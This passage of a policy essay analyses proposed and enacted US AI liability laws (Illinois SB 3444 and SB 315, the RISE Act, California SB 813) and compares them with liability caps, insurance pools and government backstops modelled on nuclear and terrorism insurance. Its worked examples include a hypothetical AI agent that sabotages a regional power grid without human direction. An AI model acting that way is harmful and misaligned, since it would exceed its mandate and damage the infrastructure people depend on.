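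A better argument is that, after a disaster, a jury may conclude that any developer whose model was involved must have been careless, even if its precautions looked sensible at the time. A safety plan written before the disaster gives the court a standard that hindsight cannot change. This would be a good reason to protect a developer that had followed a demanding plan, but not one that had followed whatever plan it chose to write.

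OpenAI gave different reasons when it backed the bill in April 2026. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team testified that the country should avoid a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements," and that state laws could help if they led toward a common federal system. A spokesperson told Wired that the company supported approaches like this because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Neither argument requires a liability shield, because states can adopt the same safety rules without changing negligence law, as Illinois later did.

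### The opposition and the law that passed

Anthropic opposed the bill. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state and local governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" in a statement to Fortune. He exaggerated, since developers would still have been liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct. The legal scholar Anat Lior was more precise, telling Munis that the law typically ignores the injurer's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous, whereas SB 3444 would have made victims prove intent or recklessness. Weil, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, said the companies would receive near-total protection in exchange for "a very weak requirement."

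Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that supported a rival bill, said the group asked people in Illinois whether AI companies "should be exempt from liability" and 90 percent were opposed. The question, as Wisor reported it, describes a broader exemption than the one in the bill, and opposition might have been lower if the pollsters had mentioned the bill's conditions. Still, Cunningham seems to have sensed similar opposition. The senator wrote in an email to Politico, according to PPC Land, that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief for developers.

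There was no final version of the bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the official record of the bill's progress, shows four committee deadlines and no vote. On May 22 the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee, where it had started.

By then OpenAI had publicly rejected the safe harbor. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate that month, in testimony that Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published in part. Niedermeyer said the company had backed the bill as a step toward national standards but had said nothing about the safe harbor, which some people mistook for an endorsement. Transformer reported that Cunningham had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI."

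The explanation is hard to reconcile with how the bill worked. SB 3444 contained very little to support besides the liability shield. It did not require developers to publish a protocol or a report. Publication was only a condition of receiving the shield, so without the shield a developer could have ignored the bill completely.

Anthropic backed a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, hire an outside auditor every year, and report serious incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. It would also have barred them from using or releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk." The attorney general could have sought up to $1 million for each violation.

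SB 3261 neither shielded developers from liability nor created new rights to sue. It required companies that run large chatbots to plan for harms such as a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, and to report deaths and injuries. Munis reported that the bill would have made developers liable if a model caused such harms, but a family seeking damages would still have had to rely on ordinary tort law.

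A revised version of SB 3261 became SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. In the engrossed text that the Senate sent to the House, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework from 2028. They must also hire independent auditors every year and publish the auditors' reports with redactions. A developer that learns of a critical safety incident must report it within 72 hours. The text no longer includes the ban on models that pose an unreasonable risk.

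Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking these rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's emergency management agency can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a separate disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts, or for failing to correct false information in it. These penalties would barely affect the example developer. If its framework promised the $400 million test that would make the blackout less likely, it could skip the test, pay the maximum first penalty and still save $399 million. But the law preserves every existing right to sue, which gives the developer a much better reason to run the test. If it skipped the test and the blackout happened, the victims could use the auditor's finding to argue that it had been careless, and it might owe them $50 billion.

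SB 315 also weakens the case for giving developers liability protection in exchange for transparency. Illinois obtained outside audits and more disclosure than SB 3444 would have produced, without giving up any of its residents' legal claims.

### The RISE Act and professional users

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, a federal liability shield for AI developers. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to combine conditional protection for developers with a transparency requirement.

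*S. 2081* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would protect a developer from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. Senator Lummis gave physicians, attorneys, engineers and financial advisors as examples. The bill sets no minimum loss, so the protection would cover a single patient's injury.

Before deploying the product, the developer would have to publish a model card, a technical document describing the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. It would also have to publish a model specification and give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures. It could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. This rule is stricter than SB 3444, which would let a developer remove trade secrets without giving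 a reason.

A developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct. It would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a significant new way the product could fail. If it missed the deadline and the omission caused a later injury, the victim could sue. The protection would never cover claims based on fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The duty to update fills a gap in SB 3444, whose protection depended on what the developer had published by the day of release.

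In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, a 2025 press release from her office, Senator Cynthia Lummis denied that the bill created "blanket immunity". The argument is that professionals already have a duty to check their work and stand behind their advice. A doctor who knows an AI product's weaknesses can catch a wrong dose before the patient takes it, while the developer cannot. Similar reasoning appears in American drug law, where a manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors.

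The reasoning works less well for third parties, who never hired the professional. Suppose an engineer uses an AI product to check a bridge design for a city, the product misses a flaw, and the bridge collapses onto passing boats. The people on the boats could sue the engineer but not the developer, because the shield covers errors in professional work no matter who is harmed. The engineering firm's insurance might cover only a small part of a large loss.

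The RISE Act would give developers almost no help with the losses that SB 3444 targeted. Its shield would not apply to the epidemic, because a person who makes a virus is not a professional serving a client, or to an AI agent that sabotaged the grid without human direction. It could apply to the hospital loss if doctors had introduced the errors by using the product to treat patients, but probably not if the hospital's computer staff had been running an agent to reorganize its files. The RISE Act would therefore suit a developer worried about many ordinary malpractice suits better than one worried about a catastrophe, who would prefer SB 3444.

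AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), a page from a physics organization that tracks science legislation, lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction.

### Private certification and California's SB 813

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have the attorney general license private organizations to set safety standards and certify AI models that met them. Developers of certified models would have some protection in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage.

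The strength of that protection depends on how legislators write it. A complete defense ends the victim's case once the developer produces its certificate. A rebuttable presumption requires the court to assume that the developer took reasonable care, but lets the victim present evidence to the contrary. If the victims of the blackout found internal messages in which engineers warned that the grid agent was unsafe, those messages could defeat a presumption but not a complete defense.

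*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar system of voluntary certification, which would protect developers when their customers misuse a model. That protection would cover the epidemic but not an agent's unprompted sabotage of the grid.

Certification improves on disclosure because someone other than the developer decides whether the developer's precautions are good enough. A private certifier could also revise its standards every few months, which a legislature could not. The danger is that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers, and a certifier that refused to approve a popular model might lose the customer to a more lenient rival. Banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid credit rating agencies in the same way, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The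 state could revoke a bad certifier's license, but it might not discover the problem until after an accident.

An insurer that inspects a developer has a stronger motive to be strict because it will have to pay if it misses something. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who considered SB 3444 a contender for the "worst state AI bill of all time," suggested to Politico that legislators require AI companies to carry insurance. This would encourage insurers to work out how large the risks are. A legislature could make such insurance a condition of a safe harbor, though developers currently could not buy nearly enough to cover the blackout.

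### How a checklist changes the incentive to be careful

Under negligence law, a court decides after the accident whether the developer took reasonable care. It has no fixed list of precautions to check against, and it can find that a whole industry was careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court decided that the industry had fallen behind and that a careful owner would have had them. If a statute had protected every owner who followed a list of standard equipment, and the list had not included radios, the owner would have won.

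The drawback of the court's approach is uncertainty. Suppose the example developer is considering the $400 million test, which would cut the chance of the blackout from 3 percent to 1 percent. Because courts make mistakes, suppose also that victims would have a 50 percent chance of winning if the developer had skipped the test, and a 20 percent chance if it had run it. The developer's expected damages are then:

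- **Without the test:** 3 percent × $50 billion × 50 percent = $750 million.
- **With the test:** 1 percent × $50 billion × 20 percent = $100 million.

The test would save the developer $650 million in expected damages, so it would be worth the $400 million.

A safe harbor that required the test would give the developer more reason to run it. The developer would owe nothing after running the test, so its saving would rise from $650 million to $750 million. If the test instead cost $700 million, the developer would skip it under ordinary negligence law but run it to earn the safe harbor. The public would benefit, since the test would reduce the expected loss from the blackout by $1 billion.

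The effect is reversed for a precaution that the checklist leaves out. A developer that had met every listed condition would owe nothing whether or not it ran the test, so if it considered only its legal bill, it would refuse to spend even $1 million on it. In this example, the safe harbor adds $100 million to the incentive for a listed precaution and removes the entire $650 million incentive for an unlisted one. Legislators would therefore have to be confident that they had listed nearly every precaution that mattered, which is difficult when the technology's dangers change with each new model.

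SB 3444 made the problem worse by letting developers write the checklist. A developer would have lost the shield if it promised the $400 million test in its protocol and did not run it before release, but it could have left the test out and still had the shield. The RISE Act is less vulnerable to this because it requires developers to disclose known failures, and professionals could avoid a product with an alarming list of them. But the victims of a catastrophe usually do not choose the product, so disclosure gives them no similar way to protect themselves.

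Even a well-chosen list of requirements cannot make a developer spend more than the protection is worth to it. If a safe harbor required the $5 billion program against the epidemic, running the program would save the developer at most $3 billion in expected damages, compared with $2 billion without the safe harbor, so the developer would still turn it down. Legislators who want the program have to require it directly or find another way to pay for it.

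### Provisions that resemble immunity

Other parts of AI bills can look like protection from lawsuits without providing it. The most important is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In March 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, arguing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development," according to PPC Land. Victims could still sue for negligence if Congress displaced only regulations such as those in SB 315. But if it also displaced negligence claims without replacing them, developers would have unconditional immunity.

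The RISE Act's preemption clause is openly part of its liability shield, because it displaces the state claims from which the bill protects developers. SB 3444, by contrast, would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. Its shield would have lapsed too, even if the federal rules offered no protection of their own. Readers of the draft Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, two federal proposals from 2026, likewise need to distinguish preemption of state regulations from preemption of victims' claims.

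Debate over those two proposals also involves a liability shield for auditors, which protects the firm that inspects a developer but does not by itself prevent victims from suing the developer. The case for it is reasonable, since few firms would inspect frontier models if one missed danger could bankrupt them. But an auditor that nobody can sue has less reason to inspect carefully. The shield would be much more harmful in a system like SB 813's, where an inspector's approval also protects the developer, because victims of a badly inspected model might then have no claim against either company.

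In November 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force called for leniency toward companies that report incidents. Leniency from a regulator reduces or waives penalties but does not affect victims' claims unless a law provides otherwise. Similarly, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

Such leniency might not persuade an AI developer to report much. Under SB 315, a first failure to report an incident costs at most $1 million, while an honest report could help victims win a suit for billions. The bill exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it does not clearly prevent a court from ordering a developer to hand them over. Legislators who want candid reports could bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence while letting them prove the same facts in other ways. The developer would then have less reason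 to hide an incident but would still have to pay for the harm. An antitrust waiver that let competing developers discuss safety together would also not change what they owed to victims.

Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 contains a harm threshold, as SB 3444 did, but uses it to decide which models to block. This threshold applies before the harm occurs and makes the rules stricter as the danger grows. Under SB 3444, a developer that crossed the threshold would have owed its victims less.

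## Caps on liability

Proposals to cap AI developers' liability usually draw on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what American nuclear power companies pay after an accident. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar layered federal scheme for AI, and *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also uses the Act as a model. Trout's 2024 proposal adapts the nuclear rules most directly.

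### The Price-Anderson Act

In 1954 Congress ended the federal monopoly on nuclear materials so that private companies could build reactors. Many companies held back because a single meltdown could have bankrupted them. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), a study for a group of energy contractors, recounts that Congress feared they would leave the nuclear program. The companies had almost no accidents to learn from, and *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress, traces their reluctance to the "perceived potential" for very large claims.

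The 1957 Act required the owner of a large reactor to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell, which was then $60 million. The government promised to pay the next $500 million, and nobody owed anything beyond $560 million. WASH-740, a government study from the same year, had estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage, so the cap was about 8 percent of that estimate.

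In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's $500 million indemnity for nuclear accidents with a charge on reactor owners. If an accident cost more than the plant's insurance covered, every owner of a large reactor would have to contribute. By 1982 the country had enough reactors for these charges to replace the federal money. In 1988 Congress raised the liability cap from about $715 million to $7.3 billion, mostly by increasing the charge.

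The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* give the current figures.

| Source of money | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance on the plant's site | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Charge of up to $158 million on each of 95 reactors | All reactor owners | $15.0 billion |
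| Surcharge of 5 percent, if needed | All reactor owners | $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

Owners have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so victims of a very large accident might wait six or seven years for the full sum. In return for the cap, owners assume all the liability, which protects the companies that supplied the reactor. Owners also give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation, so their liability is close to strict.

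If an accident's losses exceed the cap, Congress has promised to review it and take whatever action it considers necessary. Congress has not promised to pay the excess, and the Act does not specify a source for any extra money. After an accident causing $50 billion in losses, victims would have a legal right to about a third of their losses and would have to ask Congress for the rest. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

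The federal government still indemnifies reactors too small to share in the industry charge, and contractors that run the Energy Department's nuclear sites. It covers the contractors for up to $16.6 billion per accident. Brown notes that Congress twice declined to exclude gross negligence or willful misconduct, so this protection is broader than the shield in Illinois's SB 3444, which would not have protected a reckless developer. The Department of Energy (2023) told Congress that there was no adequate alternative to the indemnity, although it was defending its own program.

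No American nuclear accident has yet cost more than the plant's own insurance could pay. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 came closest. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and claims and legal costs came to about $71 million. Supporters of the Act can fairly cite this as quick and orderly compensation, but the accident did not test the industry charge or Congress's promise.

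The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors and cost the public more than $90 billion, gives a better idea of what a severe accident can cost. The Congressional Research Service calculates that owners and insurers would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident in the United States, because each reactor would trigger its own round of charges.

### What the cap is worth to reactor owners

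Critics call the cap a subsidy, since owners do not have to insure against losses above it, and have long argued that a safe industry would not need one. Published estimates of the subsidy differ by a factor of more than 30. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million per reactor per year under the 1988 rules. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000. For 95 reactors, ignoring inflation, the total would be between $57 million and $2.1 billion a year.

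The estimates vary mainly because nobody knows how likely a very severe accident is. Suppose one would cost $90 billion, of which $73.7 billion would be above the cap. The uncovered loss then averages $7.4 million a year for each reactor if the annual chance of such an accident is 1 in 10,000 per reactor, and $74,000 if it is 1 in a million. Three Mile Island provides little evidence about that chance, since the accident badly damaged the plant but cost the public little.

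Estimates of the cap's benefit also depend on what would happen without the Act. An owner worth $10 billion could not pay for a $90 billion accident under any law, so much of the cap's apparent benefit to the owner would come from bankruptcy anyway. Victims might do worse without the Act, because they would collect $10 billion from that owner and nothing from the rest of the industry. The Act compares less favorably if the owner is a very large company that could have paid more than $16.3 billion.

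### Countries with no cap

Most countries with nuclear power cap the operator's liability, often at much less than the American limit. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) lists limits of €700 million in France and 1 billion Canadian dollars in Canada. Countries that have joined both the Paris Convention on nuclear liability and its supplement add public money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports minimums of €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country itself and €300 million from the member countries together.

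Germany and Japan set no limit on nuclear operators' liability, but they require operators to show that they could pay damages of €2.5 billion for a German power plant and 120 billion yen (less than $1 billion) for a large Japanese reactor. Finland caps only what operators owe for damage abroad. Austria also has unlimited liability, but it has never run a nuclear power plant, so its law is little evidence of whether companies would build one without a cap.

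Japan is the most useful example because its operators have had unlimited liability since 1961 and still built more than 50 reactors. Germany is a weaker example because it removed its cap only in 1985, after its utilities had committed to the last of their plants. Japan's experience suggests that a country can have a nuclear industry without a cap, and that insurers will sell a limited policy to a company with unlimited liability. However, Japanese law protected the reactors' suppliers by placing all liability on the operator, so Japan is better evidence for exclusive liability than for removing all protection.

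The Tokyo Electric Power Company, which operated the Fukushima plant, had unlimited liability for the accident, but the security it was required to hold covered no more than about 2 percent of the damage. The company could not pay the rest, and the Japanese government had to step in. Still, its shareholders lost most of their investment, and the state took control of the company in 2012. A liability cap of 120 billion yen would have spared the shareholders much of that, and every other Japanese utility would have had less reason to worry about a similar accident.

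### Trout's proposal for AI

Trout's rules would apply only to "critical AI occurrences," meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A legislature could define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the thing harmed (such as critical infrastructure). Because near misses count, a developer would be strictly liable for the modest damage done by an AI agent that almost blacked out a region.

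Such a definition would be hard to apply. A nuclear accident happens at a known plant and releases radiation that inspectors can measure. But if a novice made a virus after consulting an AI model, several textbooks and a friend, lawyers could argue for years about whether it was an AI occurrence. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts similar disputes over which AI incidents would qualify for insurance.

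Once an event qualified, the developer would be strictly liable, but it could still argue that the person suing had wrongfully caused the harm or had failed to limit their own losses. Trout would make developers liable because they can usually prevent an accident more cheaply than anyone else, especially as models act with less human direction. The liability would be exclusive, so victims could not sue a power company that had put the developer's agent in charge of its grid. This is a real drawback, because the power company could also have tested the agent or kept a human operator in control.

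Trout would cap the developer's liability, for example at $200 billion, and require the developer to carry insurance. For losses too large for insurers, a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024), would make the government the insurer of last resort.

Trout thinks the cap and exclusive liability make this insurance possible. Without a cap, covering the whole of such an uncertain liability would be prohibitively expensive. Exclusive liability helps because one accident could otherwise lead to claims against the developer, its cloud provider and its customers, and insurers would have to hold reserves for all of their policies. Under exclusive liability, insurers could commit all of that money to the developer's policy.

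The argument for exclusive liability is stronger than the argument for the cap. Insurers don't need a legal cap to limit what they pay, because they can put a limit in the policy, as insurers of Japanese reactors do. A legal cap is necessary only if the law requires the developer to insure everything it might owe, and a cap of $200 billion would not make that possible. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout estimates that no company has been able to assemble more than $20 billion of cover, so at least $180 billion would be uninsured with or without the cap.

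Trout also argues that liability above $200 billion would lead developers to build or release less, without making them more careful. The 2024 paper counts this reduction as a loss, because the public benefits from AI in ways that developers are not paid for. But the later article suggests that competition has probably led developers to release products faster and more widely than is good for society. If so, the public might gain from liability that slowed them down.

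### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear power in 1957 resembled frontier AI in that a few companies wanted to use a new technology that might cause a rare but enormous accident, and insurers had no past claims to guide them. Insurers pooled their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for those it considers less safe. Its ratings tend to agree with the federal regulator's reports. Over time it has kept more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers, which suggests it has grown more confident in its prices.

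Although insurers have become more confident about nuclear risk, their pool's maximum policy is about as large, after inflation, as it was in 1957. Congress first authorized the scheme, including its liability cap, for ten years and has now extended it to 2065. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) describes the scheme as still "considered crucial for new reactor construction." A legislature that capped AI developers' liability until insurers understood the risk might find the cap hard to remove.

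The differences between nuclear power and AI mostly make AI harder to insure. American reactors stay in one place, change slowly and share a few basic designs, so an inspector can learn from decades of operation at nearly a hundred of them. An accident at one plant does not usually cause accidents at the others. A frontier model may be replaced within months, and one defect in it can cause accidents at every company running a copy.

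The owner of a single-reactor nuclear site pays an average of about $1.1 million a year for its $500 million insurance policy, or about 0.2 percent of the cover. Trout reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers might charge 6 to 10 percent for a few hundred million dollars of cover against AI catastrophes. At that rate, a $500 million policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. Trout expects that insurers would probably not offer much more than $500 million of cover at any price unless the government intervened.

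The industry charge would be especially hard to copy for AI. The owners of 95 reactors can raise $15 billion by paying $158 million per reactor. To raise the same amount, five AI developers would have to pay $3 billion each. Several developers could also face claims at once if their systems shared a defect, perhaps because they had used the same training method.

### The arithmetic of a cap

Suppose the blackout has a 1 percent chance of happening, and a $100 million safety measure would halve that chance. Suppose also that liability is strict and the developer considers only money. The measure would reduce the expected loss by half a percent of $50 billion, or $250 million. Without a cap, the developer's expected liability would fall by the same amount, so it would pay for the measure. Under a cap of $15 billion, close to the nuclear one, its expected liability would fall by only half a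 percent of $15 billion, or $75 million. It would then refuse to spend the $100 million, even though the measure would prevent $150 million more in expected losses than it cost.

A $5 billion measure that halved a 1 percent chance of the $2 trillion epidemic would be worth $10 billion to society. The developer can lose at most $100 billion, so the measure would reduce its expected losses by only $500 million without a cap and $75 million with the $15 billion cap, and it would turn the measure down in both cases.

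In general, the developer's saving from a precaution is the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the smallest of the loss, the cap and what the developer can pay.

| | $50 billion blackout | $2 trillion epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safety measure | $100 million | $5 billion |
| Value to society | $250 million | $10 billion |
| Developer's saving with no cap | $250 million | $500 million |
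| Developer's saving with a $200 billion cap | $250 million | $500 million |
| Developer's saving with a $15 billion cap | $75 million | $75 million |

A cap therefore removes the deterrent effect of damages that exceed the cap but that the developer could still pay, which in this example are those between $15 billion and $100 billion. Damages above $100 billion did not deter the developer even without a cap. Trout's $200 billion cap does not weaken this developer's incentives, but it could weaken those of a company worth $1 trillion. The $15 billion cap does some harm even in the epidemic, because the developer would no longer pay for cheaper precautions that cost between $75 million and $500 million.

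A cap weakens a developer's incentive to take precautions more under strict liability than under a negligence rule that courts apply perfectly. Under negligence, a developer that skipped the $100 million measure would be liable, since the measure was worth its cost, and would face a 1 percent chance of paying the $15 billion cap. Taking the measure would eliminate that $150 million expected bill. Under strict liability, the developer would still owe $15 billion if the blackout happened despite the measure, so taking it would save only $75 million, less than the measure costs. Legislators who want both strict liability and a cap therefore need to set the cap higher than they would under negligence.

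Copying the nuclear industry's charge also carries a risk, because every reactor owner pays the same amount after an accident, including the owner whose plant caused it. That owner would also lose a very expensive plant, whereas an AI developer might lose little besides customers. If five AI developers shared a $15 billion bill equally, the careless one would pay $3 billion, and the $100 million measure would save it only $15 million. The other four would save $60 million between them if it took the measure, so they would have a reason to press for it. But the five together would save only $75 million, which is less than the measure costs.

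### Could insurers make up the difference?

Trout expects that insurers would have to model how an AI accident could happen, because there would be too few past accidents to rely on. They would also inspect and advise developers and pay for safety research, and they might lobby for stricter regulation to reduce their own claims. Ordinary insurers often avoid such work because a competitor can copy the results or attract customers by asking less of them. Trout thinks AI insurers would avoid this problem because they would pool their capital, leaving little competition, and because developers could not drop compulsory insurance.

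The nuclear industry offers some evidence for this. Reactor owners that belong to the industry's mutual insurer must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practices. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. It is hard to say how much of the institute's influence comes from insurance, since owners also knew that another Three Mile Island could turn the public against all of them.

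An insurer could be most useful when a developer underestimates the danger. If the developer believes the chance of the blackout is 0.1 percent when it is really 1 percent, it would value the $100 million measure at only $25 million, even without a cap. An insurer with a better estimate would charge a higher premium and could offer a discount for taking the measure. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout gives more weight to overconfidence and the race for customers than to developers' inability to pay, which is a change from the 2024 paper. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

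A shared insurer could also pay for research that no single developer would fund. If the $100 million measure were a technique that all five developers could use, and each faced a separate 1 percent chance of causing a blackout, an insurer covering each of them for $15 billion would save $375 million and would therefore pay for the research.

But insurance does not solve the problem the cap created when the measure protects against only one developer's accident. An insurer has no more reason than the developer to care about losses that neither will pay. Trout's later article recommends compulsory policies of about $2 billion or more, so the measure would save the insurer around $10 million. The insurer could still require the measure as a condition of cover, but both would be better off if the developer paid an extra $20 million in premiums instead. The developer would avoid spending $100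 million on the measure, and the insurer would collect more than the $10 million it would have saved.

Under negligence law, courts often judge a company by comparing it with the rest of its industry. A single insurer covering every developer could therefore reduce its claims by keeping the industry's standards low, and would have little reason to fund research that raised them. Trout prefers strict liability partly for this reason, but a low cap weakens the developer's own incentive to take care most under strict liability.

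Trout would require insurance only for catastrophic risks at the few leading developers. They could not use captives, which are insurers owned by the developers themselves, because a developer's own subsidiary is unlikely to supervise it strictly. Legislators would encourage the developers to form a mutual, and would threaten to make insurers offer joint cover if the developers did not form one. Trout does not expect any of this to replace regulation. Nuclear insurers work alongside a federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. An agency with similar power over AI could order the $100 million measure because it is worth $250 million to the public, regardless of how much the developer and its insurer would save.

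## State backstops and public reinsurance

After a nuclear accident costing more than the Price-Anderson cap, victims would have to ask Congress for the rest of their compensation. With a state backstop, the government legally commits to pay before any accident happens. It can insure a company directly, or it can reimburse the company's insurers, an arrangement called public reinsurance.

A backstop normally sits on top of several private layers. The developer pays the first part of a loss from its own money, and its insurers pay the next part, up to the policy limit. An industry pool funded by all the developers may pay after that. The state starts paying when these layers run out, and it may stop at a ceiling. It may also pay only a percentage of the losses in its layer, so that private parties still have a reason to keep those losses down.

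### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. When they withdrew much of that cover after the attacks, Congress feared that banks would not lend against buildings whose owners could not insure them, and in 2002 it passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) explains that insurers pay no premium for the federal protection but must offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers. After an attack, the program would work as follows:

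1. The Treasury secretary certifies the attack, which must have caused more than $5 million in insured losses.
2. Federal payments begin only if the year's terrorism losses exceed $200 million across the industry.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its premiums in the lines of business that the program covers.
4. Above the deductible, the Treasury pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20 percent.
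5. Once the year's insured losses pass $100 billion, neither the Treasury nor the insurers owe anything more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*.
6. In later years, the Treasury recovers some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance.

The last step can recover more than the government paid. Suppose an attack causes $50 billion in insured losses, and the insurers' deductibles total $20 billion. The Treasury would pay 80 percent of the other $30 billion, or $24 billion, and the insurers would bear $26 billion. The law also sets an amount that the private sector should eventually bear. For 2025, it was about $53.3 billion or the whole loss, whichever was smaller, so in this example it is $50 billion. The Treasury must collect 140 percent of the gap between that amount and what the insurers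 bore. The gap here is $24 billion, so the surcharge would raise $33.6 billion. Businesses across the country would pay it, most of them with no connection to the attack.

With the same deductibles, the Treasury would pay $64 billion after a $100 billion attack but would have to recover only about $24 billion of it. It could leave taxpayers with the other $40 billion or impose a further surcharge of up to 3 percent. The program therefore resembles a loan to insurers after a medium-sized attack and a subsidy after a very large one.

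Congress intended the program to last three years but has extended it four times, once after letting it lapse for 12 days. The current law expires at the end of 2027. Rosanes (2026) reported in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* that by September 2026 both chambers had voted for another seven years but still disagreed about some thresholds. Terrorism insurance is now widely available, and insurers collected an estimated $68.3 billion in premiums for it between 2003 and 2023. But the Treasury has never certified an attack or paid a claim, so nobody knows how well the program would work. The Congressional Research Service sees little progress toward a private replacement.

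The program might already cover a few AI disasters. If terrorists used an AI system to black out a region, the Treasury could certify the attack. It could not certify sabotage of the grid by an AI agent acting alone, because the Act applies only to violence by people who aim to coerce the public or the government. If terrorists released the engineered virus, coverage could be limited because commercial policies may exclude biological attacks and the program does not reimburse life or health insurers, who would receive many of the claims from an epidemic.

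### The example losses under a layered backstop

Suppose Congress gave frontier AI a similar program. The developer, its insurers and an industry pool would bear the first $15 billion of a loss. The federal government would pay 80 percent of the portion between $15 billion and $100 billion, and the private parties would pay the other 20 percent. Nobody would owe anything for the part of a loss above $100 billion.

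| Who bears the loss | $500 million hospital loss | $50 billion blackout | $2 trillion epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private parties | $500 million | $22 billion | $32 billion |
| State | Nothing | $28 billion | $68 billion |
| Victims | Nothing | Nothing | $1.9 trillion |

Private parties pay the first $15 billion in both the blackout and the epidemic. They also pay 20 percent of the next $35 billion in the blackout ($7 billion) and 20 percent of the next $85 billion in the epidemic ($17 billion).

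For the example developer, the backstop doesn't change how much victims receive. Without it, the developer would have paid for the whole blackout and for $100 billion of the epidemic. The backstop shifts $28 billion of the blackout bill, or $68 billion of the epidemic bill, to taxpayers. Victims might be paid sooner, since a large bankruptcy can take years. Otherwise the benefit goes to the developer, its shareholders and its insurers.

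The program would help victims more if the developer were poorer. If the developer and its insurers could raise only $22 billion, victims of the blackout would receive $22 billion without the backstop and $50 billion with it. Public money helps victims when it pays for losses beyond what the developer can afford, but when it pays for losses the developer could have covered, it works like a liability cap financed by taxpayers.

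### The vaccine injury fund

The American fund for vaccine injuries collects its money in advance and handles most claims that would otherwise go to court. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine led several manufacturers to stop making it, and officials feared shortages. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Manufacturers pay into the fund through a tax on each dose, which they can pass on in the price. The tax is 75 cents for each disease the dose prevents, so it comes to $2.25 for the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

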